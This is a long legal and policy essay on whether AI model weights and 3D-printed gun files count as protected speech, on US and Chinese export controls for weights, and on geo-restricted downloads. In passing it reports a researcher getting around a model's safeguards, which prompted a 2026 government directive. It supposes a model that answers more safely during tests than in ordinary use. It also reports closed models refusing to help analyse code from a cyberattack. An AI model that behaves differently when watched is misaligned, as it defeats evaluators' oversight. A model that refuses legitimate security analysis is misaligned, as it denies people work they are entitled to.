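California is now trying to enforce its law against people in another state. On 6 February 2026, its attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney sued the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, a company in Orlando, in a San Francisco court. Insurance Journal's *California Attorney General Files Suit Against Companies for Ghost Gun Coding* (2026) reports that they accuse the two of supplying people who lack a manufacturer's licence with code for printing guns, large magazines and devices that turn pistols into machine guns. According to Bloomberg Law's *California AG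 Sues Florida Company Over ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprints* (2026), state prosecutors used code from Gatalog's website to build a working handgun.

Unlike Defense Distributed, Gatalog does not seem to refuse anyone access to its files. *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech* (2026), from the gun-rights news site AmmoLand, says that Gatalog offers them to anyone through the video and file-sharing site Odysee, and that neither defendant's website is hosted in California.

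CTRLPew and its operator, Alexander Holladay, responded within days by suing the California officials in Florida. AmmoLand's *CTRL+PEW Sues California in Federal Court Over 3D-Printed Gun Files* (2026) reports their claim that California is trying to apply its law to speech they created and host entirely in Florida. On 27 February the Florida judge found Krause's two-week-old test persuasive and denied CTRLPew temporary protection, because its complaint also lacked the facts needed to apply the test.

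The plaintiffs have since expanded their complaint and now include a licensed gun manufacturer and two Florida residents who use the files. Bearing Arms' *CTRLPEW Goes After California for Attacking His Rights* (2026) says that they are not asking the Florida court to interfere with the San Francisco case or to stop California from policing gun-making within its borders. They argue only that California may not decide what a Floridian can publish for other Floridians, though it may punish a Californian who prints a gun.

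### What a ban on recipients in one state can do

New Jersey's campaign changed the behavior of one publisher, Defense Distributed, which took its files off its website, sued, and eventually returned with a system for blocking New Jersey residents. The company has a known address, products to sell and a director who gives interviews, so it has a lot to lose from a criminal charge. The 2018 law has no obvious effect on the anonymous people who put the company's files on The Pirate Bay, because they don't have as much to lose. The DeCSS orders were limited in a similar way.

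The state has more power over people within its borders than over distant publishers. It can arrest a resident who prints a gun or passes a file to a neighbour, wherever the file came from. Prosecuting people who print guns may do more good than pursuing publishers, though the threat to publishers might still keep some people from coming across the files. The courts never had to determine how many, because the case ended before either side presented evidence.

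The Third Circuit also did not decide how far one state may burden publication in other states. Defense Distributed had sued under the Commerce Clause too, the part of the Constitution that limits how much a state may interfere with trade between states. The trial judge dismissed that claim along with the rest, and the company did not pursue it on appeal. A law that forces a publisher to choose between screening every visitor and withdrawing a file nationwide affects people in Texas and Florida who had no say in it. CTRLPew's claim that California is overreaching raises this problem directly. If the Florida court decides that claim on the merits, its ruling will be more relevant to territorial control than anything the Third Circuit decided.

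## Are model weights protected speech?

Under the Third Circuit's test, a publisher who invokes the First Amendment must show that people use its file to express something. Publishers of model weights would find this harder than Bernstein did with his encryption program, because nobody writes weights and hardly anyone can read them. But researchers exchange weights as part of their scientific work, so a publisher might still win.

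No American court appears to have decided whether model weights are protected speech, and Vagle still called the question unclear in late October 2026. In the nearest recent ruling, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won*, federal judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech when it labelled the company a "supply chain risk". She objected to the government punishing a critic, which it may not do whether or not the critic's weights are speech.

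### The case for protection

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how the government should treat open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned in its reply that the government might have to tailor its policies to the First Amendment (CDT, 2024). In a joint comment that it led with Mozilla, the group added that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

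Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, go further, relying on a 1996 ruling in Bernstein's case. In it, Judge Patel compared object code to the paper roll of a player piano, which directs a machine rather than a pianist, though the First Amendment still protects the music. Patel added that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are speech even though they are functional. Chilson and Whitehair conclude that people who publish weights have a protected interest in doing so, because weights also convey information to a computer. They think platforms that host the files, companies that run the models and people who use them to write have speech interests too.

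Patel's piano roll comparison suits a file that stores one particular song better than a file that can produce almost any text. Unlike the music on a piano roll, a language model's answers have no composer. Lawfare's 2024 essay *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing.

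Patel's ruling is also weak authority, since it came from a trial court and the Ninth Circuit's later opinion dealt only with source code. But the idea that object code can be speech has more support than its critics acknowledge. In the DeCSS case, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covers both source code and object code when one programmer passes them to another, although Rozenshtein writes that courts have wisely avoided repeating what Patel said about object code. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein* opinion, Fletcher took no position on object code because she had no evidence of how people use it to express ideas. Mark and Scher overstate that opinion when they say that the court declined to protect object code.

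A broader argument is that weights are information and spreading information is speech. The Supreme Court said something like this in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when it struck down a law that stopped pharmacies from selling data about doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. Defense Distributed cited the case in defence of its gun files, but Krause was not persuaded. She noted that the Court had assumed the data was a mere commodity, and had struck down the law because the state had set out to suppress marketing messages it disliked. The Court also said there was "a strong argument" that the data was speech, and judges outside the Third Circuit could give that remark more weight than Krause did.

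The argument from research is more promising because the audience is other researchers rather than a machine. Suppose a team finds that a model gives safer answers during tests than in ordinary use. The team can describe this in a paper, but other researchers can't look for the cause without the weights. If the team needs a licence to publish the weights, officials can delay or suppress part of the evidence for its claim.

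### The case against

Rozenshtein, a law professor, compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot interpret the weights, and a real model has billions of them. He concludes that people generally use weights to make a computer perform inference (apply the model to a new input), not to express ideas to one another.

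The Lawfare essay adds that weights have no human author. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive if the person intends to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. Nobody chose the weights, and leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin explaining what goes on inside one medium-sized model.

Whether people can read weights depends on how many there are. In the model that predicted flat prices from floor area, the weights were 3,000 and 20,000. Anyone who knows the formula can see that the first means each extra square metre adds 3,000 to the price. Economists publish such numbers all the time, and a law that required a licence to print them would plainly restrict speech. At least some weights are therefore speech. The critics' argument is about files too large for anyone to read, and it would weaken if researchers became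 much better at explaining them.

The critics have a good reply to the argument from research, which Rozenshtein borrows from Orin Kerr. The best way to explain how a new padlock works is to let someone take it apart, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. Likewise, researchers' interest in a model doesn't prove that its publisher is communicating with them.

Like model weights, a seismograph's raw output is unreadable, yet scientists publish it. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment may protect scientific data, but he thinks weights are different because people mainly use them to run a model, not to describe the world. He is surely right about most downloads, but he may not be right about a small experimental model that only a few researchers ever open.

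Rozenshtein also allows that a ban on weights could violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. He expects this to matter little, since most people can use a hosted model instead. But when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the code from an attack on the company's systems, the leading closed models refused to help. Rozenshtein also makes an exception for a release that is itself a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would apply, but he thinks the government would still win if it had an important interest unrelated to suppressing the protest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

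Another essay in Lawfare takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it admits that this is contestable. But a model's training data seems a poor guide to whether the model is speech, since spam filters also learn from human writing and few people would call them speech.

### One file posted in two ways

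No court has applied Krause's test to weights. The following example shows how a judge might do so.

A university team trains a language model with one billion parameters and posts the weights as a two-gigabyte file. In an accompanying paper, the team identifies 300 weights that the model uses to recognise questions, and invites other researchers to set them to zero and see whether the model starts treating questions as statements. Later, a company posts an identical file for businesses that want a customer-service chatbot, with installation instructions but no paper.

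Krause's first consideration is the technical nature of the code, which is the same in both cases. Weights are neither source code nor object code. They resemble object code in that computers read them and people generally don't, but unlike object code, they don't preserve the logic of a program that somebody wrote. The publisher could reply that weights do nothing until other software loads them. Defense Distributed said much the same about its gun files, which it called "mere information stores", but its complaint still failed. The technical nature of the file therefore counts against both publishers, though it does not settle either case.

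The university's readers open the file, change particular numbers and compare the results with the paper's predictions, while the company's customers run it without examining its contents. Some people will download the university's copy just to run a chatbot. A judge would need evidence of how common this is, such as follow-up papers that study the weights and commercial products that run them.

Krause also asks who is communicating with whom. She draws on the Second Circuit's DeCSS opinion, which held that the First Amendment never protects a programmer's communication to a computer, sometimes protects communication to an ordinary user, and presumptively protects communication to another programmer. The university team is addressing other researchers. The company's weights mostly direct a computer, and the Second Circuit said that a user's brief action to start a program does not turn its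 function into speech. The company did not write the sentences that the chatbot will later send to customers.

The company's purpose is for the file to work. The university's purpose is mixed, since it wants other people to test its claim, which they can do only because the file works. Krause's test allows for mixed purposes but sets no minimum for how much expression is enough.

The hardest question for the university is what, if anything, the file communicates. The paper already states the claim about the 300 numbers, and the weights let readers check it. Krause might compare the weights to the aeronautical charts that courts have treated as products. The university's best answer would be that the paper refers to particular numbers in the file, so a reader with only the paper has only part of the argument. The company could say only that its release shows its belief in open models, which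 it could also express in a press release.

On these facts the university would have a reasonable claim to First Amendment coverage, and the company would probably have none. But the two files are identical, and once the university posts its copy, the company can use it. Developers could also try to gain protection by attaching a paper to every commercial release. A judge would then have to decide whether the paper uses the weights to make its point. A technical report that describes the training method and lists benchmark scores makes sense without the weights, so it would support a much weaker claim than the university's paper does.

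### What each answer would mean for a licensing law

If the First Amendment does not cover weights, a state could license their release without special First Amendment scrutiny. Mark and Scher expect the main obstacles to come from administrative law. Courts would want Congress to authorise such an important programme explicitly, and an agency's ordinary procedures might be too slow to keep up with AI. Some licence conditions would still be unconstitutional. The Lawfare essay defending safety laws agrees that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. Judge Lin's ruling suggests that officials also could not punish a developer for its opinions by refusing it a licence.

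If the First Amendment covers weights, judges would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at what a model can do, as they did with DeCSS. The essay applies this test to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have let developers of the most powerful models certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Otherwise they would have had to take precautions against such use, which developers of open weights probably could not do.

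The essay concludes that the bill would have survived First Amendment review, since preventing mass deaths is an important interest and a law need not be the least restrictive option. The bill might have failed that review if officials rejected certificates unread or deliberately set standards that no one could meet. A safety test set in good faith would be constitutional even if some models failed it and nobody yet knew how to make them pass. The essay compares this to a ban on fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

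This is a persuasive case that the government's interest is important, but the essay says little about whether a licence would serve that interest. Under the version of intermediate scrutiny in *Junger*, the government must show that its rule reduces the harm directly and materially. That would be difficult if a Chinese developer had already released an equally dangerous model, but easier if the model were well ahead of anything the public could download.

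Language models also make it harder to separate function from ideas, because they produce text, whereas DeCSS produced an unlocked film and a gun file helps produce a gun. Chilson and Whitehair argue that any rule requiring models to answer in ways the government prefers deserves strict scrutiny. They are probably right about a rule that denies licences to models whose accounts of an election displease officials. A rule against models that give working instructions for a pandemic virus is easier to defend, because the Supreme Court has long allowed some restrictions on very dangerous speech, including speech integral to a crime.

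A licensing law that passes intermediate scrutiny may still be an unlawful prior restraint. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, such as an order that classifies AI research and forbids its publication, from administrative ones, such as a licensing scheme. The government can justify a classic restraint only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think courts would probably accept an administrative restraint on model releases, because its procedure gives developers some protection.

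Vagle would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for weights. The obvious ones are those that Fletcher found missing from the encryption rules: specific grounds for refusing a license, a fixed deadline and prompt court review. A license might be refused, for example, if tests show that the model can help a novice make a listed pathogen.

A narrow licence with these features would have a good chance of surviving even if weights are speech. The features would burden the government only modestly, except for the deadline. A censor can watch a film in two hours, but testing a model for dangerous abilities may take weeks. If the developer could publish as soon as the deadline passed, a dangerous model might be permanently released before a slow agency finished testing it. If the agency's silence counted as refusal, the scheme would have the same defect as the encryption rules.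 Congress could instead let the agency ask a judge for one short extension, and require it to explain what it still had to test.

Lawmakers could reduce the burden further by licensing only the weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms for training and running a model, which people write and discuss. A law that exempted papers and code and let outside researchers examine weights that had failed the test would interfere much less with scientific debate. It would also weaken the university's claim that publishing the file to everyone was the only way to make its point.

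### Limits outside the United States

The First Amendment binds only governments in the United States. In the European Union, the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and the freedom to share information "regardless of frontiers", but allows restrictions that are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. European judges examine prior restraints closely but do not presume them unlawful, so the legality of a licensing requirement for weights would probably depend on whether a less restrictive rule could achieve the same aim.

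China's constitution also guarantees freedom of speech, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating it. The limits on Beijing are mainly economic and diplomatic. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from releasing weights, they would lose a way to win users abroad, and Xi Jinping would have to back away from his call for open source.

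## How does export law treat weights that are already public?

US export rules do not currently require a licence to release model weights, even if the Constitution would allow such a requirement. The rules exclude most software and technology that is already public, and China proposed a similar exclusion in October 2026. An American developer can generally post weights for the first time without asking anyone, but a Chinese developer now has to register before releasing the most advanced models. It would later need a licence for them too, though the commerce ministry promises to grant it almost automatically.

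### The American exclusion for published files

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to "software" and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The regulations do not specify whether model weights are technology, software or neither. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology. If weights were neither technology nor software, the EAR's rules for those categories would not apply to them, so a developer who wants to publish weights does not need to settle this question.

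If weights are technology, § 734.7 (eCFR) takes them out of the EAR once they are "published", meaning that the public can get them and pass them on freely. Ways to publish a file include posting it on a public website, putting it in a public library, or handing it out at a conference that anyone interested can attend.

Kimi K3 appears to count as published. Moonshot's licence requires some large companies to sign a separate agreement before they use the model commercially, but that restricts commercial use, not public access to the weights. By contrast, a developer that sent its weights to fifty approved laboratories, on condition that they not share them, would not have published them.

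Under the general exclusion, published weights fall outside the EAR regardless of what they can do, even if they could help someone break into a power station. Section 734.7 does not require publishers to seek permission first, and it also covers some sharing before publication. Researchers may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author or journal editor if they intend to make it public once the journal accepts it.

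### The exceptions for encryption and gun files

Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets separate conditions. Most public encryption code has met them easily since the government relaxed its rules. The rule for gun files is stricter. A file posted on the internet stays under the EAR if it is ready to go into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool and would produce a complete gun or its frame or receiver.

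G-code is a list of movements for a machine to carry out. G-code for a rifle's lower receiver stays under the EAR when someone posts it, but G-code for a magazine does not, because a magazine is neither a gun nor a receiver. A book of pistol drawings also falls outside the exception, because a 3D printer cannot take a book as input. It is debatable whether a design file is "ready" if someone must first convert it into machine movements.

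The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created this exception in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), but the states' lawsuit in Seattle delayed it until May 2021.

The gun exception matters for AI because the department made it by amending its own regulations, without a new law from Congress. As Harvard Law Review explains, Congress barred the government from controlling "informational materials" under the law behind many American sanctions. The EAR rest on a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no such clause.

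Officials could therefore add an exception for, say, the weights of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. They might not have to consult the public first, because Congress has exempted export controls from the law that usually requires agencies to do so.

Like G-code, weights are files that a machine can use almost at once. But an official can tell fairly easily whether a G-code file would produce a receiver, while the same language model can write a love letter or a computer virus. An exception for weights would therefore need a test of which models are dangerous enough to cover. Publishers would also challenge it as a prior restraint, for much the same reasons Fletcher gave in *Bernstein*. Even a lawful exception would affect only what people under American jurisdiction post from then on.

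### The 2025 rule that left open weights out

The United States has written one general rule for model weights, and it excluded published ones. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule (formally, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The rule added an entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, to the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covers the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take almost four months to perform that many.

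The department used training computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. The threshold was about twice what the most advanced models of the time had needed, so the rule covered none of them. Sending the weights of a model above the threshold to anyone abroad would require a licence, which the department would normally refuse unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 close allies and partners. Companies headquartered in those countries could often receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely.

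The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two main reasons for leaving open weights out of its export controls. It judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks, and it thought the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. Reddie's more practical reason is that nobody can contain the worldwide distribution of weights once they are public.

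The bureau's reasons depended on how good open models were in early 2025, and they weakened when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Reddie's reason applies however capable a model is, but it only supports leaving a file alone after somebody has published it, not allowing the first release.

The rule also set a threshold for companies that train an open model further and keep the result private. The new model would be controlled if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. If the original took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could add 6 × 10²⁵ without bringing the new model under control, because that is about 23 per cent of the new total. If it added 7 × 10²⁵, or about 26 per cent, it would need a licence to send the weights abroad.

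The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than a developer would need to match the best open model. There would be little point in controlling weights when foreigners could download something just as good. If the rule were in force today, the release of Kimi K3 might have exempted some American models.

The rule also covered foreign closed models above the threshold if their developers had trained them on certain advanced chips subject to American controls. A Chinese company that trained such a model on smuggled Nvidia chips would have fallen under the rule if it kept the weights secret, but not if it published them.

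Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau said it would formally rescind the rule in a later notice and issue a replacement.

Sources disagree about whether the rule was rescinded. Harvard Law Review and *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) both describe it as rescinded. But Reddie wrote in June 2026 that the bureau was "currently" not enforcing ECCN 4E091, which suggests that it was still in the regulations. That seems more accurate, since a promise not to enforce a rule does not remove it. Officials could in principle start enforcing it again without drafting anything new, though it still would not cover open weights. According to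 Cheung and Wang, the government had not replaced the rule by August 2026.

Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling model weights. This is about right for published weights but overstated for unpublished ones, because the Commerce Department can order a particular company to get a licence, and did so in June 2026.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department on Friday 12 June, three days after it released Fable 5, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. A researcher at Amazon had found a way round the model's safeguards, and officials feared that attackers would use the workaround. The order covered Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. It was an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for something that other companies may still be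 free to do.

The letter required Anthropic to keep the models from every foreign national, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order the general shutdown that followed. Anthropic could not have used internet addresses to determine its users' nationalities, because an address indicates a user's location, not nationality. A French engineer in Ohio, for example, has an American address.

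The department had a weak legal case for treating this kind of access as an export, because users of a hosted model never receive its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three bureau opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which giving people remote access to software is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau lacked it.

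The best argument for the letter is that foreign laboratories can use a hosted model for distillation, so access may eventually transfer much of the weights' capability. Harvard Law Review compares this to working out a program's source code from its object code, which is difficult but possible. Yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive on deemed exports but helps Anthropic less where users are abroad, because sending object code to another country can be an ordinary export.

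The essay also suggests that § 734.7 gave Anthropic "a plausible out" because it excludes widely available software. This seems wrong, because the exclusion covers published files and Anthropic had only offered access to a service. Millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them could get its weights or pass them on.

On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 26 June the department exempted approved organisations, but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The models had been under the order for 18 days, and apparently no court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

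The department relied on two provisions for its directive. One lets it require a licence only for items "subject to the EAR", which published weights are not. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on 11 June, that provision would not have applied to them. The department would have had to rely on the other provision, a power in the 2018 act to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and explain why this overrode the exclusion for published material in its own regulations. An AI model could therefore be easier to control if its developer keeps the weights private than if it publishes them.

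A letter might be more useful before a release. If an American developer announced plans to publish a dangerous model, the department could tell the company that it needed a licence to send the weights abroad. The developer might reply that posting the weights would make them "published" and so take them out of the EAR. But § 734.7 covers technology that "has been made available to the public", so the government could answer that the first upload is an export of weights that are not yet public. The exclusion for manuscripts submitted to journals suggests that the drafters did not want to obstruct publication, but it does not settle the question. A developer that posted the weights despite the letter would be taking a serious legal risk.

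### China's draft export catalogue

China controls technology exports through a catalogue. Companies may not export the technologies in its prohibited section, and they need a licence to export those in its restricted section. The draft of 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26.

According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the draft would restrict large models that meet any one of three conditions. The developer trained the model with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the Biden administration chose, or the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten on widely used public tests at the time of export. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold with 2.8 trillion parameters. The new controls would not apply to its weights, which are already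 public, but they would cover a successor of the same size.

The top-ten condition would be harder to plan for. A smaller model might rank ninth when its developer finishes training it, then drop to twelfth a month later because competitors have released better ones. The developer would then no longer need a licence on that ground.

*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, reports the commerce ministry's explanation of the proposal. The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a Chinese company installs a restricted model on a customer's computers in Brazil, the controls apply. If it runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control, it can get an automatic licence. If Brazilians use the model through an API, a website or an app, the company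 needs no licence, because the weights stay with the company. The controls also don't cover small versions that run on a user's own device, even though their weights do leave China.

The ministry says the automatic licences for open-source releases would let developers export almost as soon as they report what they are exporting. Models that are already public would stay outside the controls, so people abroad could keep copying and using them.

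The October draft is milder than some Chinese scholars had suggested. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed in May 2026 that developers be allowed to release ordinary models after filing some paperwork. The most advanced models would need a security assessment, and models that bear directly on national security would generally stay closed. The October draft restricts the most advanced models but provides for a quick licence if their developers want to release them openly.

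Developers can rely on that promise only to an extent that depends partly on the draft's prohibited section, which includes AI technology for generating and altering malicious code. Technology that helps people find security flaws would only be restricted. A good general-purpose coding model can often do both. Officials might treat such a model as ordinary open-source software, or they might decide it contains prohibited technology and refuse a licence. The draft would also ban the export of large models trained on "core data", China's category for the data most important to national security. A developer that wanted to publish its weights would therefore have to know exactly what was in its training data.

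### The registration rule

One part of the Chinese scheme is already in force. Since 16 October, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries' Announcement No. 48, has required exporters to register on a government website before exporting any of the 40 listed technologies. The requirement also covers exports begun but not completed by that date, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

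Exporters must register if they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. An open release probably counts as licensing, since the developer gives people everywhere permission to use the model. But the registration form is better suited to an ordinary contract, because the exporter must state the recipient, destination country, intended use and price. A developer that posts weights on Hugging Face can state only the price with much confidence.

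At least one company has registered an open release anyway. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. The evidence that DeepSeek registered is weaker, because it comes from the account affiliated with state television, which reported that both companies had done so. Registering meant telling the government what the companies planned to export. It is not the same as getting a licence, although *China won't stop its AI from going global* calls it an "approval", and it does not show that officials tested the models or would have stopped their release.

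Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. As of early December 2026, the ministries do not seem to have published a final catalogue, so companies still have to register but do not yet need the proposed licences. The final version could change the thresholds or the promise of automatic licences.

### How the two systems compare

| What the developer does | United States | China, if the draft becomes final |
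|---|---|---|
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside export rules | Outside the new controls |
| Publishes weights for the first time | No general licence requirement | Automatic licence for restricted models |
| Sends unpublished weights to a customer abroad | Licence above 10²⁶ training operations under ECCN 4E091, which the government does not enforce | Licence for restricted models, automatic if they stay on the company's own cloud |
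| Lets foreigners use a model through an API | Not an export under the bureau's earlier opinions, though the June 2026 directive required a licence | Outside the new controls |

The United States and China differ most over access to hosted models. For 18 days the United States tried to stop foreigners from using two models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control, while it left downloadable models alone. China, by contrast, proposes to monitor the movement of weights and let companies sell access freely. AsiaOne notes that this could allow Chinese developers to keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of the technology.

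Both systems also give developers a reason to publish. Suppose a Chinese company wants to install a restricted model for a bank in Brazil. It would ordinarily need a licence for that customer, but it could instead get an automatic licence to release the weights to everyone, and the bank could then download them. The ministry might recognise the workaround and refuse, but under the draft's terms it would be easier to release the weights publicly than to sell the model to one bank. American law creates a similar incentive, because posting a model's weights generally takes them out of the EAR.

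The Chinese government would have more power than the American government over a model's first release. An American official who wants to stop a release has to find a legal basis and may have to defend the decision in court, whereas a Chinese official could refuse a licence application or leave it unanswered. Webster argues that Beijing could already stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means", and had evidently decided that models such as Kimi K3 were not too dangerous to publish. On this view, the catalogue would mainly give Beijing a regular occasion to use a power it already has.

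## What does a geo-restricted download achieve in law?

A developer who must keep a file from one country but wants it available everywhere else can post a geo-restricted download. How much legal protection this gives depends on the wording of the rule in question. An American export rule once specified which checks publishers should run. New Jersey's gun-file law applies only to recipients in the state, so a publisher can avoid it by refusing them the file. Under European guidelines, a developer's duties can shift to the company that brings the model into the European Union. A licence can withhold permission from people in a given place, but it does not stop them from downloading the file.

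### The address check in the encryption rules

The 1996 encryption rules listed the precautions that kept an online posting from counting as an export. Under the text issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (1996), the forerunner of BIS, a site had to:

- check the address of every computer that requested the file, and verify that it was in the United States
- notify each recipient that export controls covered the software and that nobody could send it abroad without a licence
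- get each recipient to acknowledge this.

A publisher could take other precautions instead if the bureau approved them in writing.

Suppose a company in Ohio followed these steps in 1997, and its site turns away a visitor in Munich. A visitor in Chicago reads the notice, clicks to accept it, downloads the program and emails it to Munich the next day. The Chicago visitor has broken the law, but the company has a good defence, because the rule required it to take precautions, not to guarantee that no copy would leave the country.

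The company also did not have to ask whether the person in Chicago was a foreigner. For encryption software, a transfer inside the United States counted as an export only if the recipient was an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country. An address check was therefore a sensible way to comply, but it would have been useless under the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, which depended on users' nationality.

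The check for an American address lasted about three years. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) replaced it with a check for foreign governments and exempted public source code from screening. A rule in the Federal Register (2000) that October confirmed that free, publicly available encryption software was also exempt.

BIS's current *Export of encryption source code and object code software* keeps the three steps for certain encryption products. A site now has to check only addresses outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom for signs of a government, such as ".gov" or ".mil". Recipients must also declare that the software is not intended for a government. A bank in São Paulo could download such a product from a site in Ohio, but a Brazilian ministry could not from its own network. An official who tried from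 home would pass the address check but would have to make a false declaration.

Even a careful publisher can't be quite certain of protection. The precautions must be "adequate" and "shall include" measures like the ones listed, so those measures seem to be a minimum and may not be enough.

This rule covers only encryption software, and an American developer who copied its procedure for model weights might end up worse off than one who posted them openly. Weights that anyone can download and pass on are generally outside the export rules. If the developer admits only American addresses and forbids recipients to send the file abroad, the weights probably do not count as published, because their further dissemination is restricted. The export rules would then apply, including the deemed-export rule, under which a download by a French engineer in Ohio might need a licence. The government does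 not currently enforce its licence requirement for weights, so this matters little now, but it would matter a great deal if enforcement began.

### Staying outside New Jersey's gun-file law

Defense Distributed tries to comply with New Jersey's law by screening who receives its files. Krause recounts that the company now sends them by encrypted transmission instead of letting visitors download them at will. It refuses everyone outside the United States, and it requires a federal firearms licence from anyone who lives in New Jersey or is there at the time.

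This screening does not quite match the statute, which exempts people registered or licensed as manufacturers under New Jersey's own law. Consider three customers from Newark:

- An unlicensed man orders from a hotel in Philadelphia. The company refuses him because he lives in New Jersey, although the statute does not seem to cover him while he is in Pennsylvania.
- A gun dealer orders from his shop. He has a federal licence but has never registered as a manufacturer in New Jersey. The company sends him the files, and in doing so it may commit the offence.
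- An unlicensed woman orders from home, gives a false address and disguises her internet connection. She gets the files too.

In the woman's case, the company has sent a gun file to the sort of person the legislature had in mind. Its defence would be that it did not know this. New Jersey's criminal code generally requires knowledge when an offence does not mention a state of mind, so the screening would be useful evidence. The defence would be weaker in the dealer's case, because the company knows where he is and which licence it asked for.

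No judge seems to have ruled on whether the screening is enough. Krause took the description from the company's complaint, and the case ended for other reasons. Refusing everyone outside the United States serves a different purpose, because federal export rules still cover some printer-ready gun files.

Screening can also affect where a publisher has to defend itself. Under *Pavlovich*, posting a file does not by itself give a distant state's courts power over the person who posted it. A publisher that also blocks visitors from that state has a stronger argument that it did no business there, but a company that mails USB drives to addresses in the state gives the state's courts a good reason to hear the case.

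### Leaving the European market

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the provider is outside the EU and charges nothing. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market" counts as placing it on the market.

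Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and write a summary of its training content. Most must also keep technical documentation, and those outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The guidelines also cover models that reach the EU inside another company's product. The developer normally counts as the provider even if it supplied the model only to customers outside the EU. But if the developer has ruled out "in a clear and unequivocal way" both the model's distribution or use in the EU and its integration into AI systems intended for the EU market, the company that brings the model in becomes its provider.

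Suppose a Canadian developer posts weights under a licence that forbids use in the EU or in products meant for sale there. The developer also blocks European IP addresses. A company in Singapore downloads the weights, builds them into a tutoring app and sells it in Spain. Under the guidelines, the Singapore company is the provider, rather than the Canadian developer.

The Singapore company must therefore summarise training data that it has probably never seen. It has also broken the licence, as would any company in its position, because a valid exclusion has to forbid what it did. In practice, the rule protects developers from customers who ignore their terms, but it does not give developers a way to supply Europe through a willing intermediary.

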